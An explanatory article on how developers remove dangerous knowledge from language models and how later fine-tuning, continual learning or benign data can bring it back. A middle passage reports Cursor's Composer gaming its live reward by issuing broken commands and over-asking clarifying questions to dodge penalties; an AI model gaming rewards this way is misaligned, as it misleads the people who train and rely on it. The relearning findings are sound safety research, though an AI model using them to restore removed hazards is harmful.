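# Continual learning after release and the return of knowledge removed from AI models

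## How knowledge is taken out of a model, and how a released model keeps changing

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, acquire knowledge from the text they are trained on. Some of that knowledge is dangerous, such as how to make a pathogen spread more easily. Developers usually respond by training the model to refuse certain requests, but this leaves the knowledge in the model, and users have found many ways to get around refusals. A more thorough approach is to make the model ignorant of the dangerous material. Developers can keep this material out of the training data, alter the finished model until it no longer produces the material, or teach the model something false instead. Before deployment, the developer runs a release test, which is a safety evaluation of one fixed version of the model, and releases the model if it cannot answer the dangerous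 questions.

A model may keep changing after release. Its developer may train it further on what users accept and reject, a customer may train it on company files, and the product around it may fetch documents or keep notes. Continual learning means updating a model repeatedly as new data arrive, without retraining it from scratch. Whether removed knowledge stays out of the model through these changes depends a good deal on how the developer removed it and which part of the system changes later.

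### Weights and training

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The weights are the numbers inside the function, often many billions of them, that determine which output it gives for each input. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes each weight as controlling how strongly one artificial neuron influences another. A fact is spread across many weights, and each weight contributes to many facts, which is the main reason it is hard to remove one subject.

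Training adjusts the weights in small moves called gradient steps. Write θ for all the weights together and L(θ) for the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts a batch of text. The gradient ∇L(θ) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a step goes the other way:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. Pretraining repeats this step over trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning continues the same procedure on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples.

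Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. It replaces a square table of weights W with W + BA, where B is a tall, thin table and A is a short, wide one. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and B has 8 columns, B and A together have 65,536 numbers to train, compared with nearly 17 million in W. Reinforcement learning uses scores instead of example text. The model produces an output, a person or a program rates it, and training makes highly rated outputs more probable.

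### Removing knowledge and implanting false beliefs

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain training data. The forget set is the data whose influence should be removed, and the retain set is the data whose influence should be kept. The idea comes from work on privacy, where a person may ask a company to delete their data from a system already trained on it. Safety researchers adopted it to remove hazardous knowledge from models.

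The simplest method, gradient ascent, flips the sign of the training step on the forget set:

θ ← θ + η∇L(θ)

Each step makes the forget set less probable. The loss has no upper limit and keeps rising as the probability of the text falls toward zero, so the steps keep changing the weights long after the model has stopped producing the text. Because the model uses the same weights for other subjects, it soon produces gibberish. Mixing in ordinary training on the retain set helps, as does stopping early.

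Negative preference optimization, which Ruiqi Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2024, builds the brake into the loss. It compares the probability that the current model gives to a piece of forget-set text with the probability that a frozen copy of the original model gives to it. Call the ratio of the two ρ. The loss is (2/β) log(1 + ρ^β), where β is a setting the developer chooses, and differentiating it gives the gradient-ascent step multiplied by

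2ρ^β / (1 + ρ^β).

At the start, ρ and the multiplier are both 1. With β set to 1, the multiplier falls to about 0.18 when the text is a tenth as probable as it was, and to about 0.02 when it is a hundredth as probable. This weakens the push to make the text even less probable, so the rest of the model is damaged less. However, the formula measures only how probable certain text is, not what knowledge remains in the weights.

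Other methods change the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Nathaniel Li and colleagues published the best-known of these methods in 2024, together with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and computer hazards. Their method fine-tunes a few layers so that hazardous text produces numbers lying along a fixed random direction, while text from the retain set produces nearly the same numbers as before. For hazardous text, the later layers then receive noise instead of content. Accuracy on the biology questions fell close to guessing, and scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

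Most published work on unlearning is on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It comes from universities, the Center for AI Safety (which led the WMDP work), and company research teams. In 2023, for example, Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich at Microsoft tried to make Meta's Llama 2 forget the Harry Potter books.

Data filtering acts earlier, by leaving dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. A developer runs a classifier over the documents meant for pretraining, discards those it flags, and trains on the rest. However, a mistake in the filter shows up only after an expensive training run, and a crude filter throws out ordinary biology along with the hazardous kind. Leading developers have used this method in products. When OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it reported that it had filtered hazardous biosecurity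 knowledge out of the pretraining data, using filters first built for GPT-4o. That month, Anthropic published its own experiments on filtering out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Knowledge editing implants a belief through a targeted change to the weights that store a single fact. In the method that Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, researchers first locate a middle layer that matters for recalling the fact. They treat one table of weights in that layer as a store that returns a value when given a key, then solve for the smallest change that makes the key for "Eiffel Tower" return a value that leads the model to answer "Rome". The original aim was to study how models store facts and to correct outdated ones with little compute. Knowledge editing has remained mainly an academic tool.

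Synthetic document fine-tuning is a blunter method. Developers have a language model write many documents, such as news stories, textbook passages and forum threads, that all treat some claim as true, and then fine-tune a model on them as if they were ordinary training text. Rowan Wang and colleagues at Anthropic studied the technique in 2025 for two safety uses. One is to replace a dangerous fact with a false version. The other is to make a model under test treat something false about its own situation as true, so that researchers can see how it behaves when an opportunity for misconduct seems real. The result is an implanted belief, which is a claim, usually false, that developers have deliberately trained or edited into a model. "Belief" here is shorthand for answering and acting consistently as if the claim were true.

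These measures leave models in different states. A model trained on filtered data never had the knowledge, while an unlearned model's weights are derived from weights that encoded it. A model with an implanted belief has learned a claim that almost all the other text it processes may contradict.

### Updates that change the weights

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual life of a model as four steps: train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. The weights stay fixed while people use the model. In periodic retraining, the developer meanwhile collects feedback, trains and evaluates a successor, and replaces the old model with it on a particular day. A full run on all the old and new data is slow and expensive, so developers also continue training from the existing weights and mix in older data.

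Some companies are releasing new versions more often. Elon Musk confirmed in March 2026 that xAI was upgrading its Grok 4.20 model weekly, according to BASENOR's *Grok 4.20 Is Live* (2026), a vendor's blog post. This is weak evidence that the model's weights change every week, since an upgrade could be new weights or just new instructions and tools around the old ones.

Other companies can retrain a model too, and if its weights are open, they don't need to ask permission when they do. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, the coding company Cursor made Composer 2.5 from Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, by pretraining it further on a large body of code and then applying reinforcement learning. Any tests that Kimi 2.5's developer had run were therefore on different weights from the ones Cursor's users received.

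Owners of closed models may still sell fine-tuning as a service. Google's Vertex AI platform lets customers adapt Gemini models with LoRA, Transformer reports. Some startups want this training to be ongoing. Engram, founded in 2025, trains existing models further on a customer's own information and combines the result with structured notes and document search, according to AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure*. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, its founders imagine everyone having a model that is always training. Noeri, which announced $110 million of funding in November 2026, uses its home page, *The plural of intelligence*, to promise specialized AIs that keep learning from real work. The company speaks of upgrading both tools and models, and it is not clear how much of the learning is stored in the models' weights.

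The clearest case of a product that has learned from live use is Cursor's. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day, each of which the user can accept or ignore. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company trains on those choices. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

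0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so training pushes the model to speak up only when p is above a quarter. The calculation needs data from the current version of the model, which means that Cursor has to put each new version in front of users before it can take the next step. One round took 1.5 to 2 hours. The model that came out of this made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate.

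Cursor later extended the method to Composer, which edits files and runs commands on a user's behalf. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues), which Daily Dose of Data Science dates to March 2026, describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor gathers billions of tokens of interactions and turns them into rewards based on whether the user kept the edit or sent an annoyed follow-up. It then updates all the weights, evaluates the new version for regressions, and deploys it if the results are good. At that pace, Cursor could release more than thirty versions a week. The measured gains for Composer 1.5 were modest. Edits persisted in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%.

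Some of the changes were unintended. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a penalty. In another episode, it asked more and more clarifying questions because it could not be penalised for code it had not written, and its rate of editing fell until monitoring caught the problem. Both episodes show behaviour drifting under live feedback in ways the developer discovered only afterwards, but they concern coding habits and are not evidence about dangerous knowledge.

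The Oxford essay illustrates a future problem with an invented assistant called CodeBot, whose weights change as users accept or reject its suggestions. Cursor's products come close to CodeBot. The main difference is that Cursor works in batches and evaluates each one, so users have a fixed model between updates. "Frozen" and "continually learning" are therefore two ends of a scale, with the time between versions ranging from months to hours.

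Reinforcement learning from this kind of feedback trains a model on its own outputs and a score, and does not directly teach it to reproduce a document the user had open. It is probably a poor way to add facts the model never had, but a more plausible way to make an output common again after unlearning had made it rare. Fine-tuning on a customer's files differs because it trains the model on the text itself.

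The March account may no longer describe how Cursor trains its models or which models it serves. In early November 2026, the company's home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, listed xAI's Grok under the heading of models.

### Memory and retrieval

When a chatbot seems to learn about a user, its weights usually don't change. The product saves text and later places it in the context window, the text the model reads before it answers. ChatGPT remembers details about its users this way, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, takes notes on preferences and feedback through a feature called auto memory, according to Hornstein in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI*. If an operator deletes the notes, the model behaves as it did on the day of release.

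Retrieval-augmented generation works the same way with documents. The system searches a database or the web for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the context window. Researchers at Meta introduced the method in 2020, and ChatGPT and Gemini now use it whenever they search the web.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that an operator can delete a harmful document from a retrieval system, while nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. But a model can use information from a passage it reads even if its weights lack that information, so evaluators can't assume that its abilities will stay the same just because its weights do.

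A few research designs fall between the two groups. Google's Titans architecture, first published in December 2024, attaches a small memory module to a larger core model. The core stays frozen, while the module updates its weights during use whenever the incoming text differs from what it predicted. Someone who inspected only the core would therefore miss anything the module had learned.

### What the leading labs say

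Google DeepMind and Anthropic both described learning after release as unfinished work in early 2026. According to Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026), Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said that Google was exploring whether models can keep learning in the wild after training ends. A month later, at a summit in India, he described current systems as "kind of frozen" before they are released and named continual learning as one of the things missing for general intelligence, Asianet Newsable reported.

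Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in February that the company was working on a single model that learns on the job, and that it had a good chance of succeeding within a year or two. He also doubted that such learning was necessary. A context of a million tokens holds what a person might need days or weeks to read, and a coding agent that reads a whole codebase in effect learns right away what a newcomer would take months to learn. On this view, broad pretraining and a long context may be enough for most of the economic value, and memory would matter more than weight updates.

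By autumn researchers still described continual learning as an open problem. In September, Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, asked what technical obstacle might keep the world of 2036 from being full of superintelligent machines. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra named a failure to solve continual learning as part of the answer. In late 2026, memory and retrieval are widely used, customer fine-tuning is an ordinary commercial service, and one company's coding products are a well-documented example of frequent weight updates from live use. None of the statements from the large labs describes a flagship model whose weights change as people talk to it.

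### Catastrophic forgetting

The main technical reason for this caution is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier knowledge or skills when a network trains on something new. Researchers first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago. In the gradient step above, if L measures only the error on the new data, there is no penalty for a step that ruins performance on the old data. Transformer notes some evidence that forgetting may be worse in larger language models.

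A model can be kept from getting worse at old tasks by storing all the old data and retraining on everything each time, but this is often impractical, and not only for chatbots. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) used five years of Bosch data on 25 product configurations. A model there has to learn each new configuration without getting worse at those still in production, and the machines generate too much sensor data to store and retrain on repeatedly. Continual-learning methods cut cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with the alternatives, which included plain fine-tuning.

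Such methods come in a few kinds. Replay mixes a sample of old data into the new. Penalty methods add a term to the loss that grows as important weights move away from their earlier values. Others freeze the old weights and train added ones, as LoRA does, or let some weights change quickly and others slowly, as Nested Learning does. Google researchers published Nested Learning in November 2025 and tested it on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. Researchers disagree widely about how far along the field is. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that Nested Learning probably just makes the model forget a little less. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He has founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents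 that learn continuously.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative observes that the weights behind safe behaviour are not walled off from the weights behind everything else, so a model that can forget a skill can also forget its safety training. Unlearning can be undone in the same way, because it is also late training, usually brief, that follows much longer training in which the model learned the knowledge being removed.

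Methods that keep a model from forgetting during later training can also bring back removed knowledge. A developer who replays a sample of the original pretraining data will retrain the model on the forget set unless the sample is filtered. A penalty that keeps the weights near their earlier values protects the removal only if those values come from after the unlearning. If they come from the original model, the penalty pulls the weights back toward values that held the knowledge.

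## What it means for knowledge to be gone

On a test of dangerous biology with four options per question, guessing earns about 25%. A model may score 25% for any of three reasons. It may never have learned the material, because its training data did not contain it. It may have learned the material but had it erased, leaving nothing in the weights that would help to recover it. Or the weights may still encode the material, but the model no longer uses it in its answers. Researchers often call such knowledge suppressed.

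The difference between lost and suppressed knowledge matters mainly to people looking for a prompt that draws out the answers while the weights stay fixed, but it matters much more once training resumes. A model that never learned the material, or lost it entirely, has to learn it from new data that contain or imply it. A model with suppressed knowledge may need only a small change to its weights to recover it, and training on another subject may happen to cause that change.

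### A low score with the knowledge intact

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) set up a case in which they knew exactly what a model had learned. They invented 200,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birthday and a university, and pretrained a language model on statements about 100,000 of them. They then trained it to answer questions about those people, and finally trained it on questions about 20,000 people it had never encountered. Within 150 steps of this last stage, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to around 10%.

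Pretraining had taken 80,000 steps, so it seemed unlikely that 150 more had erased what the model learned. To check, the researchers fine-tuned copies of the model from different points in training on half of the old questions, then tested them on the other half. The halves did not overlap, so a model that had lost the birthdays in the second half could not have relearned them from the first. Yet accuracy on the second half returned to nearly 100% for copies from the first 150 steps, and to 96% for the copy from the end of training, which scored about 20% without this fine-tuning.

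Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. They argue that performance depends on both knowledge and "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to a given task, and that the early steps damaged only the alignment. The weight changes fit this explanation. The first 150 steps changed the weights in nearly the same space of directions as the earlier question-and-answer training, apparently undoing it, while later steps changed them in other directions. Still, "task alignment" is partly a name for whatever the recovery training restored, and the evidence for the recovery is stronger than the evidence for the explanation.

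This experiment was not an attempt to remove knowledge, so it shows that accuracy can collapse while knowledge stays almost untouched, but not that deliberate unlearning has this effect. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) provides evidence that it does, because language models with near-zero accuracy after unlearning regained the lost behaviour with brief further training.

### The never-trained control

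A low score is thus a poor definition of "gone", so researchers instead compare the unlearned model with a never-trained control, which is a model trained from scratch without the forget set. The control is a natural standard because it cannot hold traces of data it never processed. Unlearning tries to reach the same result for much less than the cost of a full training run. Building a control for a large model would require the expense that unlearning is meant to avoid, so researchers mostly build controls for small models.

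The standard is less precise than it sounds, because two controls do not match each other exactly. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, planned to treat two models as equivalent if the distance between their answer distributions was below 0.03. But models with identical training histories that differed only in random seed were at least 0.040 apart on average, so the threshold was too strict even for them.

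*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) examines methods that use only gradients computed on the forget set. A model's response to such a method depends on the order of its earlier training stages, which the method has no information about, so no such method can match the control for every training history.

A model can match the control's answers almost perfectly and still relearn the removed knowledge faster than the control learns it. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They pretrained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, the forget set, and a control on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the control's output probabilities in both languages, instead of running an ordinary unlearning algorithm, until the difference was close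 to zero. When they trained both models on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster.

They also trained a model with random starting weights to copy the same control. It gave the same outputs as the other two, but it learned Korean at nearly the same pace as the control. The advantage must therefore have come from the weights the bilingual model started with. Copying had not changed those weights enough to remove the knowledge they held. An experiment with multiplication and division as the forget set gave the same result.

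### Why equal outputs can come apart

Many settings of a model's weights can give the same outputs, so testing the outputs cannot distinguish them. Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*, argued that output-based metrics often miss information left in a network's intermediate layers. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, worked out what happens to such hidden differences between models when training resumes.

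They treat a model as two parts. The body turns an input x into features φ(x), a list of numbers, and a final layer with weights W combines them into the output. Suppose model A has one feature with value 1 and a weight of 1, while model B has one feature with value 2 and a weight of 0.5. Both output 1. Now train only the final layer for one step, with step size η = 0.1 and an output gradient g = −1, meaning that a higher output would reduce the loss. The update is

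w ← w − ηφg.

Model A's weight rises to 1.1, and so does its output. Model B's weight rises to 0.7, and because its feature is larger, its output rises to 1.4. The two models' outputs were equal before the step and now differ by 0.3.

The output changes by −ηφ²g, so the size of the feature counts twice, once in the change to the weight and once when the weight multiplies the feature again. With several examples, the product φ(xᵢ)·φ(xⱼ) takes the place of φ², and it determines how much a step on example i changes the output on example j. Let K be the table of these products for all pairs of examples. Proposition 3.1 concerns a retrained model and an unlearned model with equal outputs on those examples. Take one step on each example in turn, starting afresh each time, and write Δᵢ for all the resulting differences between the two models' outputs. Then

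Σᵢ ‖Δᵢ‖² / (η²‖gᵢ‖²) = ‖K(retrained) − K(unlearned)‖²,

where the double bars, squared, mean the sum of the squared entries. In the small example the left side is 0.3²/0.1² = 9, and the right side is (1 − 4)² = 9.

Because this is an equality, any difference between the two tables shows up after a single step on some example. However, the proposition does not determine which model learns faster. If model A were the unlearned model and B the control, the unlearned model would learn more slowly. A difference in features is therefore a reason to expect the models to diverge, but it does not by itself prove that knowledge remains.

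Dolgova and colleagues then tested eight unlearning methods on ViT-Tiny, a small image classifier, removing 20 of the 100 classes in the CIFAR-100 image collection. To see how useful each model's features remained, they also froze them and trained a new final layer to recognise kinds of flowers. The control's ordinary test score is low because it was never trained on the 20 removed classes.

| Model | Accuracy on the forget set (%) | Ordinary test accuracy (%) | Accuracy on flowers (%) |
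|---|---|---|---|
| Never-trained control | 0.0 | 70.8 | 90.3 |
| Influence unlearning | 100.0 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| Representation unlearning | 2.8 | 70.6 | 85.6 |
| LTD | 0.0 | 65.9 | 85.5 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.0 | 67.4 | 84.4 |
| SalUn | 0.9 | 66.3 | 80.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.3 | 65.0 | 79.6 |
| AMUN | 2.1 | 65.4 | 78.0 |
| Random labels | 0.4 | 65.1 | 75.5 |

Representation unlearning came closest to the control on average across the standard scores, which also include accuracy on the retain set, but its features on the forget set were further from the control's than those of any other method. The researchers then gave each model a new final layer, trained on the retain set and half of the forget images, and tested it on the whole forget set. Representation unlearning had one of the largest gaps from the control on this test. Across the methods, a larger mismatch in features generally went with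 a larger gap, although some models scored above the control and others below it.

Influence unlearning barely changed the original model, which still recognised every removed class. But when the researchers replaced its final layer with one trained only on the retain set, accuracy on the removed classes fell to zero, even though the features had not changed. A final layer trained without examples of a class does not learn to choose that class, however well the features separate it from the others.

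The random labels method, which trains the model on forget images with randomly chosen labels, caused another kind of damage. It scored almost 15 points below the control on flowers because it destroyed features that retraining would have kept. Restoring missing features and removing surplus ones generally made the models behave more like the control. Adding random features did not give the same improvement on flowers.

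Matching the control may require features the original model never had. Dolgova and colleagues built a mathematical example in which an easy shortcut predicts the label everywhere, while a second pattern predicts the right label in the retain set and the wrong one in the forget set. On the full data the second pattern cancels out, so the model learns only the shortcut. A model retrained without the forget set, however small that set is, comes to rely on the second pattern. Unlearning by training on random labels never makes the original model rely on it. Gradient ascent does, but can take nearly as long as retraining.

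Similar mismatches appeared in a second small classifier, ResNet-56, while on a dataset of house numbers most methods left the features close to the original model's. These are all small vision models, and forgetting a class of images is very different from forgetting how to make a pathogen, so the percentages are weak evidence about language models. The proposition applies more readily to language models, since they also usually end in a linear layer, but it covers just one step of training on that layer alone.

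### Measuring what is left

If suppressed knowledge gives a model a head start, a researcher can measure the head start. Let T be the amount of training a model needs to reach a set score on the removed material. The savings are

S = 1 − T(unlearned) / T(never trained),

with the same data and training settings for both models. If the unlearned model needs 200 steps and the never-trained control needs 1,000, then S = 0.8. A value of 0 means no head start, and 1 means that the model had already reached the score. In the example with one feature, let A be the control and B the unlearned model, and keep the output gradient at −1. Raising the output from 1 to at least 2 takes A ten steps and B three, so S = 0.7, although the two models began with identical answers.

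The idea is much older than neural networks. In *Memory* (1885), Hermann Ebbinghaus wanted to measure "hidden but yet existent dispositions", the remains of things a person can no longer recite. He memorized lists of 13 nonsense syllables, waited, and timed himself learning them again. After 19 minutes, relearning took 58% less time than the first learning. After a day it took about 34% less, and after a month still about a fifth less. Most language models can't be compared with their own first attempt in this way, because their first learning of a subject is mixed up with the rest of pretraining, so they have to be compared with the control instead.

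Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*, explain when the savings score S has a simple meaning. If memory strength grows in proportion to study time, learning a list first took time L, and a fraction f of its strength remains after a delay, then relearning only has to restore the missing part. That takes (1 − f)L, so the savings equal f. This equality may not hold when learning is not linear. Neural networks often learn quickly at first and then level off, so S = 0.8 does not show that 80% of the information is still there.

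Research on unlearning includes closely related measures. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes the Anamnesis Index, which is near 1 when unlearning has worked and well below 1 when a short relearning time suggests that some information remains. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) proposes another measure of how quickly forgotten data come back.

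Zhou tested unusually carefully what the head start consists of. Zhou taught a language model with 1.5 billion weights invented facts such as "Myrorak's element is zoridium". Other copies of the model received the name and the answer separately, or a wrong answer to the same question. All of them then trained on about 3,000 new facts, which made the old ones fade. Relearning a fact took about 0.69 fewer steps if the model had once learned it than if it had only seen the name and the answer separately. Teaching a completely new fact took just under four steps, so the saving was about 18% of that number. Copies taught a wrong answer learned the right one no faster than copies that had seen the name and the answer separately, so the head start probably didn't come from practice at answering questions about Myrorak.

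Forgetting in this experiment was only partial, and the learned facts still had a small advantage before relearning began. The advantage in early learning remained after Zhou adjusted for this initial difference, but the effect is modest and comes from one model.

Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, came much closer to complete forgetting. They trained speech recognition models on German, then switched them abruptly to French. Accuracy on German fell to 25.9%, against 25.4% for a model given shuffled audio. When German training resumed, these models reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models trained only on French, so S = 0.143. The figure was 12.8% against models that had begun with English, which suggests that a little of the head start came from knowing any related language. Similarly, people adopted abroad as children may remember nothing of their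 first language but relearn its sounds faster than others do.

Most of the German was gone by this measure. The rest was mainly in the earliest layers, which process basic features of sound, and replacing those layers with ones from a French-only model removed much of the advantage. It is therefore better to treat erasure and suppression as two ends of a scale. A positive S also does not identify what has survived. A safety team would worry much less about a model that kept some familiarity with virology vocabulary than about one that kept a protocol.

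The result also depends on how the researcher retrains the model. Zhou found the largest advantage after about two steps and almost none by sixteen, when all the models were close to their ceiling. Lee and colleagues tried several learning rates and reported the fastest recovery, which is sensible if the concern is that someone will deliberately restore the knowledge. Even then, S near zero rules out a head start only under the kinds of training that researchers have tried. A negative value does not mean that the knowledge is more thoroughly gone. Zhou's models with the wrong answer relearned slightly more slowly than the comparison group, probably because the wrong answer interfered.

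### A fact the model can work out

A harder case for these definitions is a fact that a model lacks but can derive. Suppose a developer removes the sentence "Ruth is Ana's grandmother" from a model that still knows that Ruth is Dan's mother and that Dan is Ana's father. The model works out the right answer when asked who Ana's grandmother is, so the unlearning would be judged a failure on a quiz. But a control trained without that sentence would also work out the answer, and would need just as little training to state it directly, so S would be about zero and the unlearning would be perfect by the standard definition.

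The right verdict depends on what the developer wanted to remove. Lee and colleagues distinguish two aims. In work on privacy, the forget set is literally part of the training data, and the control trains on everything else. In work on dangerous capabilities, the forget set is a collection of examples of an unwanted ability, and the control's training data leave out everything directly related to that ability. The verdict then depends on what counts as "directly related". If the two sentences about Dan count, the control cannot answer and the unlearned model fails the comparison. If they don't, both models answer and the unlearned model passes.

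The three conditions still hold in this case, but they describe only what the weights store, not what the model can answer. Neither a correct answer nor a wrong one proves whether the removal worked. To test whether the model stored the fact or derived it, a researcher can also remove one of the premises. If the model then stops naming Ruth, it had been deriving the answer. If it still names her, it probably still had the fact in some form.

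The premises behind dangerous knowledge are often ordinary science that the developer wants the model to keep. Removing a conclusion is therefore effective only if the model cannot reason its way back to it from those premises. Later training that improves the model's reasoning could restore the conclusion without adding any dangerous documents, and a control model given the same training would recover it too.

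## Removed knowledge that returns after training on other things

A model can lose a fact and then infer it from what it still knows. Removed knowledge can also return when the model trains on harmless data that neither contain nor imply it, which researchers call benign relearning. Someone who keeps training an unlearned model could therefore check the new data, find nothing wrong with them, and still bring the removed knowledge back.

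### How training on one input changes the answer to another

A model uses the same weights for many inputs, so a training step on one input usually changes its answers to others. For example, suppose a model has two weights and answers an input (x₁, x₂) with w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Both weights start at 1, so the model answers 1 to both (1, 0) and (0, 1). The developer wants to remove the first answer and keep the second. Unlearning changes the weights to (0, 1), so the first answer falls to 0 and the second stays at 1.

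Someone then trains the model on a third input, (0.6, 0.8), whose correct answer is 1.4. The unlearned model answers 0.8, which is 0.6 too low. Gradient descent on the squared error can only move the weights along the input, so it adds a multiple of (0.6, 0.8) until the error is gone. Because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, that multiple is 0.6:

(0, 1) + 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.36, 1.48)

The model's answer to (1, 0) has risen from 0 to 0.36, although it never trained on that input. The answer the developer wanted to keep has also risen, from 1 to 1.48.

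How much of the removed answer returns depends on the overlap between the new input and the removed one. For a training input of length 1 whose first coordinate is c, the removed answer comes back to c², so an overlap of 0.6 gives 0.36 and an overlap of 0.1 gives 0.01. If the later training also includes (0, 1), to stop the kept answer from drifting, the weights eventually return to (1, 1), the only weights that give both correct answers. The removed answer then follows from the new data, so this is reacquisition.

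A control model trained only on the answer to keep would also have the weights (0, 1), and the same step on (0.6, 0.8) would take it to the same 0.36. Only recovery beyond the control counts as relearning, so the unlearned model has relearned nothing here. The example shows how unrelated training can move a removed answer, but not why an unlearned model would recover more of it than a control. That requires a model with more than one layer. Two such models can give the same answers from different internal features, and Dolgova and colleagues proved that they will then usually diverge once training resumes. If the lower layers of an unlearned model still pick out the removed subject, a small change in the layers above may be enough to bring the answers back.

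### Facts that return together

Researchers who retrain an unlearned model have to make sure they are not simply teaching it the removed facts again. To avoid this, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, chose facts that don't help in guessing one another, such as the years of twentieth-century events. They unlearned all the facts in a set from Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, then retrained the model on 628 of them and tested it on the other 157. Because the retraining facts gave no clues to the held-out ones, correct answers on the test had to come from something left in the weights.

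They measured success by a recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out questions divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For knowledge from pretraining, the rate was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods tested, including the WMDP method that turns hazardous text into noise. Some of that rate could come from guessing, because the questions had four options. If the original model scored 60%, a model that had lost everything would still score about 25% by guessing, for a recovery rate of 25/60, or 42%. The 88% is still far above what guessing would give.

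Deeb and Roger argue that unlearning had taught the model a general tendency to hide this kind of fact, and that retraining on some of the facts removed the tendency for all of them. Stronger unlearning did not help much. The event years still came back even when they applied one method so strongly that accuracy on the knowledge they wanted to keep fell to 25%.

Results differed on the dataset of random birth years for invented people, which the researchers had to fine-tune into the model before removing them. Two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%. A model that had never learned the birth years reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, so there is little sign that those two methods left any of the knowledge behind. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does. If so, benchmarks that teach a model invented facts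 shortly before removing them may overstate how durable unlearning would be for knowledge of biology acquired over trillions of tokens.

The 628 retraining facts were not strictly harmless because they came from the forget set, so someone could repeat this by accident only by training on part of what the developer had removed. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, used data closer to ordinary training data. They made a Llama 2 model memorize an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel, then unlearn it. They tested the model by giving it the first half of each of 15 short passages and comparing its continuation with the real one, using a score that measures how much of the wording matches in order. The score was 0.84 before unlearning and 0.19 after unlearning with gradient ascent. They then fine-tuned the model on general facts about the main characters, written by GPT-4,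 with no text from the excerpt, and the score rose to 0.78. With negative preference optimization, which makes weaker updates as the text becomes less probable, the score fell to 0.03 after unlearning and rose to 0.72 after fine-tuning.

This is strong evidence of relearning, because a model can't get a novel's exact sentences from a description of its characters. The same researchers' test on hazardous knowledge is harder to interpret. They trained an unlearned model with 7 billion weights on general background passages based on public articles, after checking that the passages did not answer any test questions. GPT-4 then graded the model's answers to 70 WMDP questions on a scale from 1 to 10. The average was 5.92 for the original model, 1.27 after unlearning by gradient ascent, and 6.2 after training on the background passages. Four other unlearning methods gave similar results, with final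 scores between 4.97 and 6.14.

The model thus ended slightly above where it had been before the removal. Part of the gain may therefore come from the background passages or from a greater readiness to answer, and only a never-trained control could separate these effects from recovery. The result also depended on the question format. When Hu and colleagues tried the WMDP researchers' unlearning method, the model easily regained its ability to answer multiple-choice questions correctly, but they could not get it to complete sentences about the removed material.

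To find out what might cause such recoveries, Hu and colleagues tested a much simpler case. They had a model memorize long lists of first names in which "Anthony" was repeatedly followed by "Mark", then made it unlearn the lists until it never produced the pair. Next they trained it on the same lists, cut off at "Anthony". "Mark" was nowhere in the new data, yet as "Anthony" became more probable, so did "Mark" after it. When the original lists had contained the pair seven times, the model produced it in 8% of tests after 7 training steps, 48% after 12 and 100% after 17. When they had contained it three times, the figure after 17 steps was 23%, and when they had contained it once, the pair did not return.

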